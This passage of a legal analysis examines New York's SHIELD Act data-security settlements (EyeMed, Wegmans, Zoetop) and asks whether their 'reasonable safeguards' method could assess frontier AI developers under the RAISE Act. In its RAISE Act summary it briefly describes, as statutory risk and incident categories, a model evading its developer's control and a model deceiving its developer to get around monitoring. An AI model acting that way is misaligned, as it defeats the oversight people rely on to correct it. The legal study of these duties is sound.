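# New York's "reasonable safeguards" settlements as a model for judging AI safety protocols

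## The data security law, the AI law and the question between them

New York's Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security (SHIELD) Act of 2019 requires businesses that hold certain private information about New York residents to protect that information with "reasonable safeguards". The state Attorney General enforces the requirement mostly by negotiating settlements after something has gone wrong, such as attackers breaking into a company's mailbox or a company leaving a cloud storage container open to anyone on the internet. In the settlement, the office typically describes what happened and which protections it thinks the company should have had.

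From 1 January 2027 the same office will enforce the RAISE Act, a New York law on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Can a method developed in cases about breached mailboxes and open storage containers be used to judge whether an AI developer tested and protected its models adequately? The answer depends partly on legal power. The RAISE Act, in the amended form the governor signed in March 2026, does not copy the SHIELD Act's duty. It contains no general requirement to keep reasonable safeguards around an AI model, so the Attorney General cannot simply bring the same kind of case under it. The answer also depends on whether the method is a sound way to compare what a developer did with what it should have done, regardless of who uses it or whether the legislature copied the duty.

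### What section 899-bb requires

The SHIELD Act revised New York's breach notification rules and added a data security duty, General Business Law section 899-bb, which the Attorney General enforces. Senators introduced the bill at the Attorney General's request, according to the heading in LegiScan's *Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act* (2019).

The official text, the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, sets out the duty in one sentence. Any person or business that owns or licenses computerized data containing a New York resident's private information must "develop, implement and maintain reasonable safeguards" for the security, confidentiality and integrity of that information, through to its disposal. The duty depends on whose information it is, so a company with no premises in the state can owe it. A company can violate section 899-bb without suffering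 a breach, and a breach is not a violation if the company's safeguards were reasonable.

In the 2019 text, "private information" means a name or other identifier together with a sensitive item such as a social security number, a driver's licence number, a usable financial account number or biometric data. It also includes a user name or e-mail address with the password that opens the account. It does not include model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how an AI model behaves. An AI company therefore already owes the SHIELD Act's duty for its New York customers' login details, but not for the model they use.

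A business can establish that it complies in two ways. One is to be a "compliant regulated entity", which means being subject to another data security regime and complying with it. The statute lists the federal privacy rules for financial firms and for health care, Part 500 (the detailed cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services) and any other data security rules of a federal or New York agency. An insurer that violates Part 500 cannot rely on Part 500 to qualify. But the definition refers to compliance with "any" of the listed regimes, so a company subject to two of them could argue that complying with one is enough.

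The other way is to run a data security program with reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. Here the statute gives fourteen examples:

| Kind of safeguard | Examples in section 899-bb, shortened |
|---|---|
| Administrative (6) | Put someone in charge of the program; identify foreseeable risks; assess whether existing safeguards control them; train and manage staff; choose capable service providers and bind them by contract; adjust the program as the business or circumstances change |
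| Technical (4) | Assess risks in network and software design; assess risks in processing, sending and storing information; detect, prevent and respond to attacks and failures; regularly test and monitor key controls |
| Physical (4) | Assess risks of storage and disposal; detect, prevent and respond to intrusions; guard against unauthorized access or use from collection to disposal; erase information within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it |

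Six of the fourteen are about identifying risks and checking whether the controls work, which makes them the most obviously relevant to AI testing. None of the fourteen is a specific technical measure, such as a minimum password length, a rule on multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) or a period for which a company must keep its logs. Anyone who wants that detail has to look in other regulations, industry standards or the settlements.

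The examples follow the words "such as", which usually signal an open list. A company that lacks one item has therefore not broken the law for that reason alone, and the Attorney General can fault a company for omitting a measure that is not in the table. The word "reasonable" also precedes each group, so a program that follows the list protects the business only if its safeguards are reasonable. This wording gives an enforcer good grounds for treating the fourteen items as broad categories, though a cautious compliance officer might use them as a checklist.

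Under section 899-bb, a business with fewer than 50 employees, under $3 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or under $5 million in assets needs safeguards appropriate to its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of the information it collects. The section has no similar provision for larger businesses. A court could well read the same considerations into "reasonable", since it would be strange to hold a regional shop chain to a global bank's standard, but a larger company would have to argue for that reading.

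A company that fails to comply automatically violates section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's general ban on deceptive business practices. The Attorney General has to show only that the company's safeguards fell short, not that it deceived anybody, and can then ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties. Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York*, the law firm's notes on a 2024 webinar with Attorney General Letitia James and two of her senior staff, puts those penalties at up to $5,000 per violation. The legislature has since extended section 349 to unfair and abusive conduct, and Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General may sue on those new grounds.

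Section 899-bb creates no private right of action, so people whose data leaked cannot sue under it. Judges would ordinarily work out what a word like "reasonable" means case by case, in private lawsuits. Under this law, that work falls largely to one public office and the companies it investigates.

### From an incident to a settlement

Much of the office's information about breaches comes from the companies. Under the SHIELD Act's notification rules, a business that has to warn New York residents about a breach must also tell the Attorney General when it is warning them, what the notice says and roughly how many people it is warning. Unauthorized access to private information counts as a breach even if nothing is stolen and nobody is harmed. A business that decides an accidental disclosure was harmless must still write down its reasons, and if the incident affects more than 500 residents,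 it must send those reasons to the Attorney General within ten days.

Jane Azia, then chief of the office's consumer protection bureau, explained in the webinar that cases also begin with consumer complaints, press reports, experts' warnings and the staff's experience as customers. Insiders are another source. In September 2026 the office published an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at companies that develop AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

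The Attorney General then investigates. Executive Law section 63, published by the New York State Senate as *General duties*, lets the office issue subpoenas, take proof and "make a determination of the relevant facts" in cases about repeated or persistent illegality. A company can ask a court to throw out a subpoena, but Azia described a general presumption that the office's subpoenas are proper. The office's conclusions from the documents and testimony become the findings in the eventual settlement. No court has tested these findings, and the company often signs without admitting them.

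While it investigates, the office works on what Azia called a dual track, hoping to settle but preparing to sue. A settlement is usually either an assurance of discontinuance or a consent order, which is a settlement backed by a court order. The choice depends on the type and seriousness of the misconduct.

A separate subdivision of section 63 covers the assurance of discontinuance. Wherever the Attorney General could sue to enforce a state law, the office may instead accept a company's promise to stop the practice that violated it. The company may also agree to pay the reasonable costs of the investigation. The subdivision does not require a judge to approve the promise. If the company later breaks it, evidence of the breach is "prima facie proof" that the company violated the underlying law, which is sufficient unless the company rebuts it.

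This matters a good deal for a standard as loose as "reasonable safeguards". Suppose a company promises in an assurance to keep its login records for a year. Section 899-bb does not require this, but once the company has signed, discarding the records after six months is enough to establish that it broke section 899-bb, unless it has a good answer. The assurance has made the open standard specific for that company. Other companies are not bound by it, though their lawyers can read it and draw conclusions.

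If talks fail, the office goes to court. Section 63 allows it to apply for an injunction, restitution and damages on five days' notice when a business has engaged in repeated or persistent illegality. Kelley Drye compares the proceeding to summary judgment, in which a court rules on the evidence without a full trial. "Repeated" illegality includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a single lapse that exposes thousands of customers' records can qualify.

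A company facing that prospect has reasons to settle whether or not the findings are right, since a trial is slow and public and the settlement may cost less than the defence. The office also has a reason to settle, because a judge might reject its reading of "reasonable". The findings are therefore strong evidence of what the Attorney General's staff think a company should have done, but much weaker evidence of what the law requires.

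### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, their own protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can sue a large developer on a short list of grounds, for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department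 of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, receives developers' reports and may write regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced its contents on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer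 or user. The definition excludes risk from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a frontier model.

The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects, several of which resemble the examples in section 899-bb. The developer must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, whether its mitigations are adequate, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights and when it updates the whole framework. But while the SHIELD Act requires a business to have reasonable safeguards, the AI law requires a large frontier developer to have a framework and follow it, and sets no general standard for how good the safeguards in it must be.

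The amended Act's operative provisions use the word "reasonable" four times, but never to describe a safeguard. The word qualifies a developer's belief that an incident has happened, the timetable for sending summaries to DIGIT, the precautions DIGIT takes with confidential reports, and a defence for statements that a developer made in good faith. The nearest thing to the SHIELD Act's duty is in the legislative findings at the start of the Act, where the legislature mentions "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" and the need for developers to take due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. Such findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they do not impose a duty of their own.

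The two statutes also differ in what brings a case to the Attorney General's attention. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: access to the model weights results in death or injury, the developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk comes to pass. The fourth, which can occur without casualties, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone would therefore not trigger a report, although stealing a file of social security numbers would immediately trigger the SHIELD Act's notice requirement. Under the codified section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the reports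 go to DIGIT, which must consider passing them to the Attorney General where appropriate but need not do so. An enforcement practice that depends on a steady supply of reported breaches would have far fewer incidents to work from under the AI law.

By late 2026, New York was well into preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks. A week later the Attorney General announced an AI unit that will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and also draw on the SHIELD Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The same lawyers may well apply both statutes.

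The start date had not moved by the end of November. By then, federal pressure on state AI laws had produced an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of the RAISE Act. One of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Even without that change, the bill would preserve generally applicable law, and a data security statute that covers every business holding residents' private information seems likely to qualify.

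## EyeMed: one breach judged by a reasonableness standard and by a detailed rule

EyeMed Vision Care arranges eye-care benefits for people with vision insurance and for employees whose employers fund their own plans. In June 2020 an attacker got into one of its email accounts, and three sets of officials later investigated. The New York Attorney General applied section 899-bb. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates EyeMed as an insurance licensee, applied Part 500. Four other states applied their own consumer laws and the federal health privacy rules. Since the settlements all concern the same breach, comparing them shows fairly clearly what an open standard like "reasonable safeguards" can establish and what a more detailed rule adds.

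### The intrusion

The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, number 21-071, which the law firm Seyfarth dates to 18 January 2022, sets out the case against EyeMed. Its first seven paragraphs describe what happened. Some of EyeMed's clients, which are insurers and employers, sent it enrollment information through a particular email account. On 24 June 2020 an attacker logged in with the account's username and password and gained access to everything in it. The attacker connected from several internet addresses, some outside the United States, and EyeMed did not notice for a week.

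On 1 July the attacker used the account to send about 2,000 phishing emails to EyeMed's clients. The emails looked like a request for proposals and were designed to trick recipients into giving away their login details. EyeMed's IT staff saw the messages going out, clients wrote in to ask about them, and the company blocked the attacker the same day.

The mailbox contained six years of emails, with information on about 2.1 million people, 98,632 of them New Yorkers. The information varied by person but included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, Medicare numbers, birth certificates and medical diagnoses. Forensic investigators confirmed that the attacker could have copied all of it and could not rule out that the attacker had done so. EyeMed began notifying people and regulators on 28 September, almost three months after it discovered the breach, and continued until the following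 January. The Attorney General recorded this timetable but made no finding against the company about it.

### The four findings

Paragraph 8 of the assurance lists four areas in which the Attorney General concluded that EyeMed had fallen short of section 899-bb.

The most persuasive point concerns authentication. EyeMed had not required multi-factor authentication for the mailbox, even though anyone could reach the account through a web browser and it contained a large volume of sensitive information. The Attorney General also had evidence that EyeMed knew it should use this protection, because for years the company had required it for its VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff reach a company's network from outside. The attacker got in with a username and password, and a second factor is the usual defence against someone who has obtained both.

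In criticizing the mailbox's password requirements, the Attorney General again pointed to its web access and sensitive contents. EyeMed required only eight characters for the mailbox password and allowed six failed login attempts before locking the account. But it required at least twelve characters for accounts with elevated privileges, such as administrator accounts, which the Attorney General took as evidence that EyeMed understood why complex passwords matter. The office also called the password the attacker used "insufficiently complex", without describing it.

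It is much less clear that a longer password would have helped. In its *Consent Order* (2022), which settled the Part 500 case, the New York State Department of Financial Services noted that investigators never established how the attacker got in, but that EyeMed thought phishing was the likely explanation. A person who types a password into a fake login page gives away twelve characters as easily as eight, and an attacker who has the right password doesn't need six guesses. The finding still stands because section 899-bb doesn't require a breach, but an investigation prompted by a breach can end in findings about weaknesses that had nothing to do with it.

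The Attorney General faulted EyeMed's logging because it left the forensic firm unable to determine what the attacker had looked at. EyeMed's Microsoft email licence kept logs for no more than 90 days and did not record which messages somebody had opened or what they had searched for. This probably made the reported breach larger, since a company that cannot tell which messages an intruder read has to assume that the intruder read them all. Better logs alone would not have kept the attacker out, although closer monitoring might have picked up the foreign logins sooner. On this finding, the Attorney General offered no evidence that EyeMed knew better, and the assurance does not identify another EyeMed system with fuller logs.

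Finally, the Attorney General found it unreasonable to leave personal information in the mailbox for up to six years. EyeMed should have copied it to more secure systems and deleted the old messages, "particularly in light of the unreasonable protections" described in the other three findings. The disposal example in section 899-bb covers information that a business no longer needs, but the Attorney General objected to where EyeMed kept this information and did not say that the company no longer needed it.

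The retention finding therefore depends heavily on the others. If the mailbox had been as secure as the systems EyeMed should have moved the information to, there would have been less reason to move it. This makes sense as an analysis of risk, because weak protection makes an intrusion more likely and a store of old messages makes it more damaging. But it also means that EyeMed's four failings were not independent, and that another company cannot tell from the assurance how long it may keep emails in a well-protected mailbox. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, drew the narrower lesson that a written retention policy is unlikely to satisfy a regulator if employees don't meaningfully follow it.

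In paragraph 8, the Attorney General did not cite a published security standard, the practice of other insurers or an expert's opinion. The office gave no source for its view that eight characters are too few for a password or that six login attempts are too many. Footnotes record that EyeMed later finished introducing multi-factor authentication for email, reduced the number of permitted login attempts and bought a licence that allows it to keep logs for up to a year. Those changes suggest that the measures were feasible, whether or not a court would treat them as evidence of fault.

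### Inferring knowledge from what the company did elsewhere

In place of an outside benchmark, the Attorney General relied on EyeMed's own behaviour for the authentication and password findings. The argument can be put in steps:

1. EyeMed used a protective measure for one kind of access.
2. It therefore knew what the measure was for and was able to operate it.
3. The mailbox was exposed enough, and its contents sensitive enough, to need similar protection.
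4. EyeMed left the measure out, so its safeguards were not reasonable.

An enforcer can use this argument to rebut a company's claim that it never thought of the measure, and to weaken a claim that the measure was impractical. It also seems fairer than holding a company to a standard it may never have read, since the company chose the benchmark itself.

The weak point is the third step. A VPN can open up a company's internal network, and an administrator can change systems and other people's accounts, so a company might sensibly reserve its strictest controls for VPN and administrator access. The Attorney General did not describe what an intruder could have reached through EyeMed's VPN or compare that risk with the risk to the mailbox. Most readers will still accept that the mailbox deserved strong protection, because it held the medical and identity records of 2.1 million people. In a less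 obvious case, the argument would mostly be about whether the two settings are comparable. The same difficulty would arise if an AI developer ran a test on one model but not on another.

EyeMed was already extending multi-factor authentication to email when the attacker got in. The Attorney General noted this in a footnote, adding that the company had failed to extend it to the enrollment account in time. The blog Data Protection Report objected that the office appeared to be using partial security measures as evidence against the company that had adopted them. It warned that this approach may discourage companies from introducing a measure that they cannot apply everywhere at once.

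The objection has some force. A large company can rarely add a new control to every account at once, so some accounts will still lack it if a breach happens partway through. But having a rollout in progress can't be enough to clear a company of blame. It seems better to ask how quickly the company acted and which accounts it protected first. An account that held six years of enrollment records and that anybody could reach from a web browser seems like one to protect early.

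The best evidence of how quickly EyeMed acted comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services. EyeMed moved its email to Microsoft's Office 365 in December 2018 but did not start introducing multi-factor authentication there until March 2020, and it finished on 18 September 2020. The company therefore waited about fifteen months to begin work that took about six. That delay is a stronger criticism than the VPN comparison, and citing it doesn't penalize the company for having started the rollout. The Attorney General's assurance gives only the month the rollout ended.

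The Attorney General's findings omit another fact that would have strengthened the evidence of knowledge. Nine employees shared one username and password for the mailbox. EyeMed had an internal policy that prohibited using email accounts in this way, according to the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), the settlement with the four other states. EyeMed's own staff were breaking a rule it had made for email accounts, so this evidence doesn't depend on showing that a VPN and a mailbox are comparable. The New York assurance requires EyeMed to forbid shared accounts in future, but sharing is not among the reasons for finding that the company violated the law.

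### The promise in the privacy policy

Paragraph 9 of the assurance concerns what EyeMed told the public in its online privacy policy: "We follow generally accepted industry standards to protect the personal information submitted to us". The Attorney General concluded in paragraph 10 that EyeMed had violated section 899-bb, section 349 and Executive Law section 63.

A violation of section 899-bb is automatically a violation of section 349, so the Attorney General did not need the privacy policy to establish the section 349 violation. The policy supports a separate claim of ordinary deception, that EyeMed told customers it protected their information in a certain way and then did not. That claim could succeed even if a court disagreed with the Attorney General about what section 899-bb requires. It could also apply to a company that had no statutory duty to keep reasonable safeguards but had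 made such a promise.

But it requires different evidence. To prove that the statement was false, the Attorney General would have to show what the generally accepted industry standards were in 2020 and that EyeMed did not meet them. The assurance quotes the policy and goes straight to the violations without showing either.

The point might have been hard to prove for multi-factor authentication. Kennedys' *NYDFS issues new guidance on required use of MFA* summarizes guidance in which the Department of Financial Services called it a "common problem" that companies had no multi-factor authentication on cloud services such as Office 365, even though most VPN services required it. EyeMed had done the same. If many companies had this gap, EyeMed could argue that it was no worse than its industry. The Attorney General could answer that an accepted standard is different from common practice, but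 would then have to identify the standard. The comparison with EyeMed's own VPN avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what other companies did.

### The same breach under Part 500

The Department of Financial Services settled with EyeMed for $4.5 million in October 2022. The department concluded that the company had violated seven provisions of Part 500, covering the cybersecurity program, written policy, risk assessment, access privileges, multi-factor authentication, disposal of old information and annual certification.

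The multi-factor authentication requirement shows most clearly how a detailed rule can reduce what a regulator has to prove. From 1 March 2018, Section 500.12(b) required multi-factor authentication for anyone reaching a company's internal networks from an external network, unless the chief information security officer had approved in writing a control that was reasonably equivalent or more secure. The Department had to show that the mailbox lacked multi-factor authentication and that EyeMed's security officer had not approved a substitute. It did not have to argue that the mailbox's contents were sensitive or that EyeMed knew better, or decide whether the rollout was too slow. An unfinished rollout, which can count in a company's favour under a reasonableness standard, is close to an admission of a violation under this rule.

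EyeMed could still have argued that email hosted by Microsoft was not part of its "internal networks." The Department treated Office 365 as a way into those networks, but it was still explaining the rule's scope after the breach. Its June 2021 guidance, described by the law firm Alston & Bird, made clear that it expected multi-factor authentication on externally exposed and third-party applications too. According to the National Law Review's *NYDFS FAQ provides clarity breach notification and security requirements*, the Department also published an answer stating that the requirement covers both self-hosted and cloud email. The detailed rule had narrowed the possible dispute from what was reasonable to what "internal networks" meant, but had not removed it.

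The Department has since made the rule broader and simpler. From 1 November 2025 it requires multi-factor authentication for all user access to all information systems, as Mondaq's *NYDFS releases and revises comprehensive multi factor authentication FAQs* explains. Even a simpler rule like this needs upkeep. In December 2025 the Department published several new answers to frequently asked questions, and it amended two of them early the next year.

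The rest of Part 500 is much less precise. In a December 2021 letter to the industry, the Department described multi-factor authentication as one of the few technical controls in its regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance on Multi-Factor Authentication* (2021). Much of the regulation depends on the company's own risk assessment. That assessment must be "sufficient to inform the design of the cybersecurity program", which leaves about as much to judgement as "reasonable" does.

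EyeMed had paid outside firms to audit its IT controls and review its business risks. The Department found that these reviews did not meet the standard and that none had addressed the information stored in the mailbox. It also found that EyeMed still had not carried out a compliant assessment more than two years after the breach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Department of Financial Services' EyeMed Settlement Emphasizes Risk Assessments* (2022) treats this as central to the case. Part 500 requires a company to base both its cybersecurity program and its written policy on the risk assessment, so an inadequate assessment put EyeMed in violation of three provisions.

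The remaining findings were easier to reach. EyeMed failed to limit access privileges under section 500.07 because nine people shared one login. It also violated the disposal rule in section 500.13 by keeping six years of old emails with no process for deleting them. McKeon's *EyeMed Vision Care to Pay $4.5M to NY Over Healthcare Data Breach* quotes the Department's announcement, which claimed that the missing controls could have prevented the event or limited its scope. This is hard to dispute for disposal, at least, because an intruder cannot read deleted emails.

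Part 500 requires a company to certify every year that it complies, and EyeMed had done so for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020. EyeMed maintained that it had acted in good faith, but the Department found all four certifications improper because the company had not been in compliance. Section 899-bb gives the Attorney General no comparable tool. When a company certifies compliance despite a security failure, it also makes a false statement to its regulator, and the regulator needs no evidence of what the signer believed.

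Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Regulator Says Even One Access Control Failure Can Invalidate Years* (2022) draws from this the severe lesson its title suggests. The order doesn't quite establish that lesson, because the Department relied on several failings, including the risk assessment, and did not explain which failing made which certification wrong. EyeMed certified its compliance for 2017 on 15 February 2018, two weeks before the multi-factor authentication requirement took effect and ten months before the company moved to Office 365. The lack of multi-factor authentication on the new email system therefore cannot have made the 2017 certification wrong.

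Part 500 could also have mattered in the Attorney General's case, because EyeMed was subject to both it and the federal health privacy rules and so might have claimed to be a compliant regulated entity under section 899-bb. The Attorney General's findings do not discuss this. The Department's later conclusions would have made it hard for EyeMed to rely on Part 500, and the four other states alleged violations of the health privacy rules, though no court ruled on the Department's conclusions or the states' allegations.

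### The other states, the class action and the sums paid

Oregon, New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania settled with EyeMed in May 2023 for $2.5 million, again without an admission. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2023) singled out the shared password when it announced the agreement. The states relied partly on HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which state attorneys general can enforce. HIPAA's security rules impose specific duties on risk assessment, passwords and access, so the states' allegations resemble the Department's more than the New York Attorney General's.

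| Issue | New York Attorney General, section 899-bb | New York State Department of Financial Services, Part 500 | New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs and three other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multi-factor authentication | Finding | Violation | Recorded as a fact; alleged failure to verify users' identity |
| Weak password rules | Finding | Mentioned, but not a separate violation | Alleged violation |
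| Limited logs | Finding | Not charged | Recorded as a fact, but not a separate allegation |
| Six years of emails | Finding | Violation | Alleged unfair or deceptive practice |
| Login shared by nine people | No finding | Violation | Alleged failure to control access |
| Inadequate risk assessment | No finding | Three violations | Alleged violation |
| The company's own statements | Privacy policy quoted | Four improper certifications | No particular statement challenged |

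All three groups objected to the missing multi-factor authentication and the old emails. Only the New York Attorney General treated the limited logs as a separate violation. An open standard let the office do this without finding a provision about logs, although the Department may simply have chosen not to pursue the point.

The Attorney General made no finding about EyeMed's risk assessments, although they had overlooked the mailbox and section 899-bb mentions risk assessment several times among its examples of reasonable safeguards. In the EyeMed assurance, the office judged whether the company had the right controls, not whether it had looked properly for the risks those controls were supposed to address. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to apply the method to the testing of AI models.

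People whose information was in the mailbox also sued, and their case came closest to having a judge assess EyeMed's security. In its *Opinion and Order* of September 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio allowed a negligence claim to continue and dismissed the other claims. EyeMed had focused on whether the breach had injured the plaintiffs. At that stage it did not dispute that it owed them a duty of care or that it had violated that duty, so the court did not have to decide what security would have been reasonable.

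The parties then agreed to settle for $5 million, with EyeMed denying any wrongdoing. In July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio preliminarily approved the settlement for a class of about 692,000 people (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). The court scheduled a final approval hearing for 7 January 2026, according to *$5M EyeMed Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit Over June 2020 Data Breach*.

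EyeMed paid the Department $4.5 million, seven and a half times the $600,000 it paid the Attorney General, but the two cases differed in too many ways for the amounts to show which standard is more powerful. The Department charged EyeMed with failings that the Attorney General left out, including four years of improper certifications. It was also acting as the regulator of a company that needs its licence, and it imposed a civil penalty under the Financial Services Law. The Attorney General's assurance doesn't identify the $600,000 as a penalty or break it down.

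The two offices may also have been penalizing different harms. The Attorney General counted 98,632 New Yorkers, while the Department's press release, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, referred to hundreds of thousands of consumers. The Department said it had considered the gravity of the violations and EyeMed's cooperation, which it called commendable, but did not explain how it arrived at $4.5 million. The $2.5 million for the other states was based on another combination of laws, and those states could divide it as they chose.

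## Findings against retailers, an education-technology firm and others

The Attorney General has settled with many other companies over weak data security, but not always under the SHIELD Act. Among the cases below, only the one against the supermarket chain Wegmans clearly rests on section 899-bb. In the others, the office asked whether the company's safeguards were adequate, but it relied on a student privacy law or the company's own promises, or announced the settlement without naming a law. The cases that rest on other laws are useful here because the RAISE Act has no equivalent of section 899-bb.

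### Wegmans: a penalty without a known intruder

Wegmans kept customer records in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where two of its storage containers were open to anyone on the internet. A security researcher told the company about one of them on 5 April 2021 and heard nothing for a week, according to Data Protection Report's *More New York SHIELD Act guidance* (2022). When he tried again, Wegmans investigated and found that the container had been open for about 39 months, since the company created it in January 2018. It held a database backup with more than three million records of customers' email addresses and passwords. In May, Wegmans found a second container, open for about 30 months since its creation in November 2018, that held names, addresses and values calculated from driver's licence numbers.

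The Attorney General announced a settlement in June 2022. Akin Gump's *Warning for Businesses* (2022), a law firm's summary of the assurance, sets out five areas in which the office found fault:

- **Access controls.** Wegmans had not restricted access to the containers when it set them up.
- **Passwords.** It protected many passwords with an outdated method called SHA-1.
- **Assets and assessments.** It had no inventory of the cloud assets that contained personal information and did not assess the security of its cloud databases.
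- **Logs and monitoring.** It kept logs of its cloud assets for only 30 days and did not run security tests on them.
- **Collection and retention.** It kept the values derived from licence numbers indefinitely, without a reasonable business purpose.

The office concluded that these practices violated section 899-bb. It also found Wegmans' privacy policy deceptive, because the policy called the security of customers' information a "top priority". Wegmans neither confirmed nor denied the findings.

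State AG Report, a digest of state enforcement news, also gives the figure of 39 months. But the duty in section 899-bb took effect only in March 2020, so that figure overstates how long Wegmans was violating that law. The duty applied for roughly the last thirteen months of the first container's exposure, which is still a long time to leave a customer database open to the public.

Akin Gump stresses that there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data or even accessed it. Unlike people who sue in federal court over a data breach, the Attorney General did not have to show concrete harm. The lack of evidence is also weak reassurance, because Wegmans kept only 30 days of logs and could hardly have known whether a stranger had copied the database in 2018 or 2019. If the office had needed proof of misuse, Wegmans would have benefited from its own poor record-keeping.

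Companies usually store a "hash" of each password, a scrambled value calculated from it, so that a thief who steals the file has to guess passwords and check whether each guess produces the same value. The SHA-1 hashing method makes this guessing too easy. Wegmans had started moving to a stronger method in 2016, and the Attorney General attributed the move to SHA-1's deficiencies. As with EyeMed, the office inferred what the company knew from what it had done elsewhere. The inference is stronger here because both methods protected the same kind of password for the same kind of account, whereas the EyeMed inference depended on treating a VPN as comparable to a mailbox.

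Wegmans converted each password when the customer next logged in. This was a sensible start, since a company can't recover a password from its hash, but it did nothing for customers who never came back. The exposed backup still contained more than 1.8 million passwords protected with SHA-1. Wegmans could have applied the stronger method on top of the old hashes, or deleted them and asked those customers to choose new passwords. It did stop storing passwords with SHA-1 in January 2020, two months before the duty in section 899-bb took effect. Under that section, the finding is therefore probably best understood as concerning an old backup that Wegmans had left in an open container.

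The missing inventory largely explains how that could happen. A company that doesn't know what it has stored in the cloud is unlikely to check who can open it, keep adequate logs of it or delete it. Unlike in the EyeMed case, the office faulted the company for failing to look for its risks, which is closer to what an enforcer would need to decide about an AI developer's testing.

The researcher's unanswered message is not among the five findings. Ignoring it added about a week to an exposure of more than three years, so the delay probably made little difference. But the lapse showed that outsiders had no reliable way to alert Wegmans to a flaw, and the settlement requires the company to provide one.

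### Zoetop: reasonable security as a promise

Zoetop Business Company owned the online clothing retailers SHEIN and ROMWE. In June 2018 attackers got into its network and stole the login details of 39 million SHEIN accounts and about 7 million ROMWE accounts. More than 800,000 of the accounts belonged to New York residents. Zoetop did not detect the intrusion and learned of it from its payment processor, which had heard from a credit card network and a bank. It discovered the theft of the ROMWE login details two years after the attack.

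The breach happened before the legislature passed the SHIELD Act, so the October 2022 settlement does not allege that Zoetop violated section 899-bb, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Attorney General Settlement Highlights Challenges of Username and Password Breaches* (2022) points out. The Attorney General relied on Zoetop's privacy policy, which promised "reasonable technical, administrative, and physical security measures". The office found that the company's measures were not reasonable, so it could treat the promise as false.

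The findings nevertheless look much like those against Wegmans. *Attorney General James Secures $1.9 Million from E-Commerce SHEIN and ROMWE Owner* (2022), the office's announcement as republished by the blogger Dissent, describes failures in four areas. Until August 2018, Zoetop hashed passwords with an algorithm already known to be inadequate. It stored some customers' credit card numbers in plain text and did not scan its systems to find out where it kept card data. It did not regularly scan for vulnerabilities from outside its network or review its audit logs. It also had no comprehensive written plan for responding to an attack, and it was slow to protect customers after this attack.

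Zoetop hashed passwords with MD5, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as widely regarded as insufficient for that purpose since at least the mid-2000s. Zoetop had more than a decade to replace it. The evidence of Zoetop's knowledge comes from the security profession, whereas the evidence against Wegmans came from the company's own behaviour. An enforcer who can show that experts rejected a method years ago doesn't have to show that the company used something better elsewhere in its business.

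The plain-text card numbers are harder to judge. Zoetop generally did not store full card numbers, but because of a configuration error, its systems wrote some to a debug log, a file for diagnosing faults, when a transaction failed. Davis Wright Tremaine comments that this kind of problem can affect companies with strong security practices. It seems harsh to call a company's security unreasonable because of one obscure file. Zoetop's failure to scan for stored card data is a stronger ground for criticism, because a scan might have found the file whatever had caused the error.

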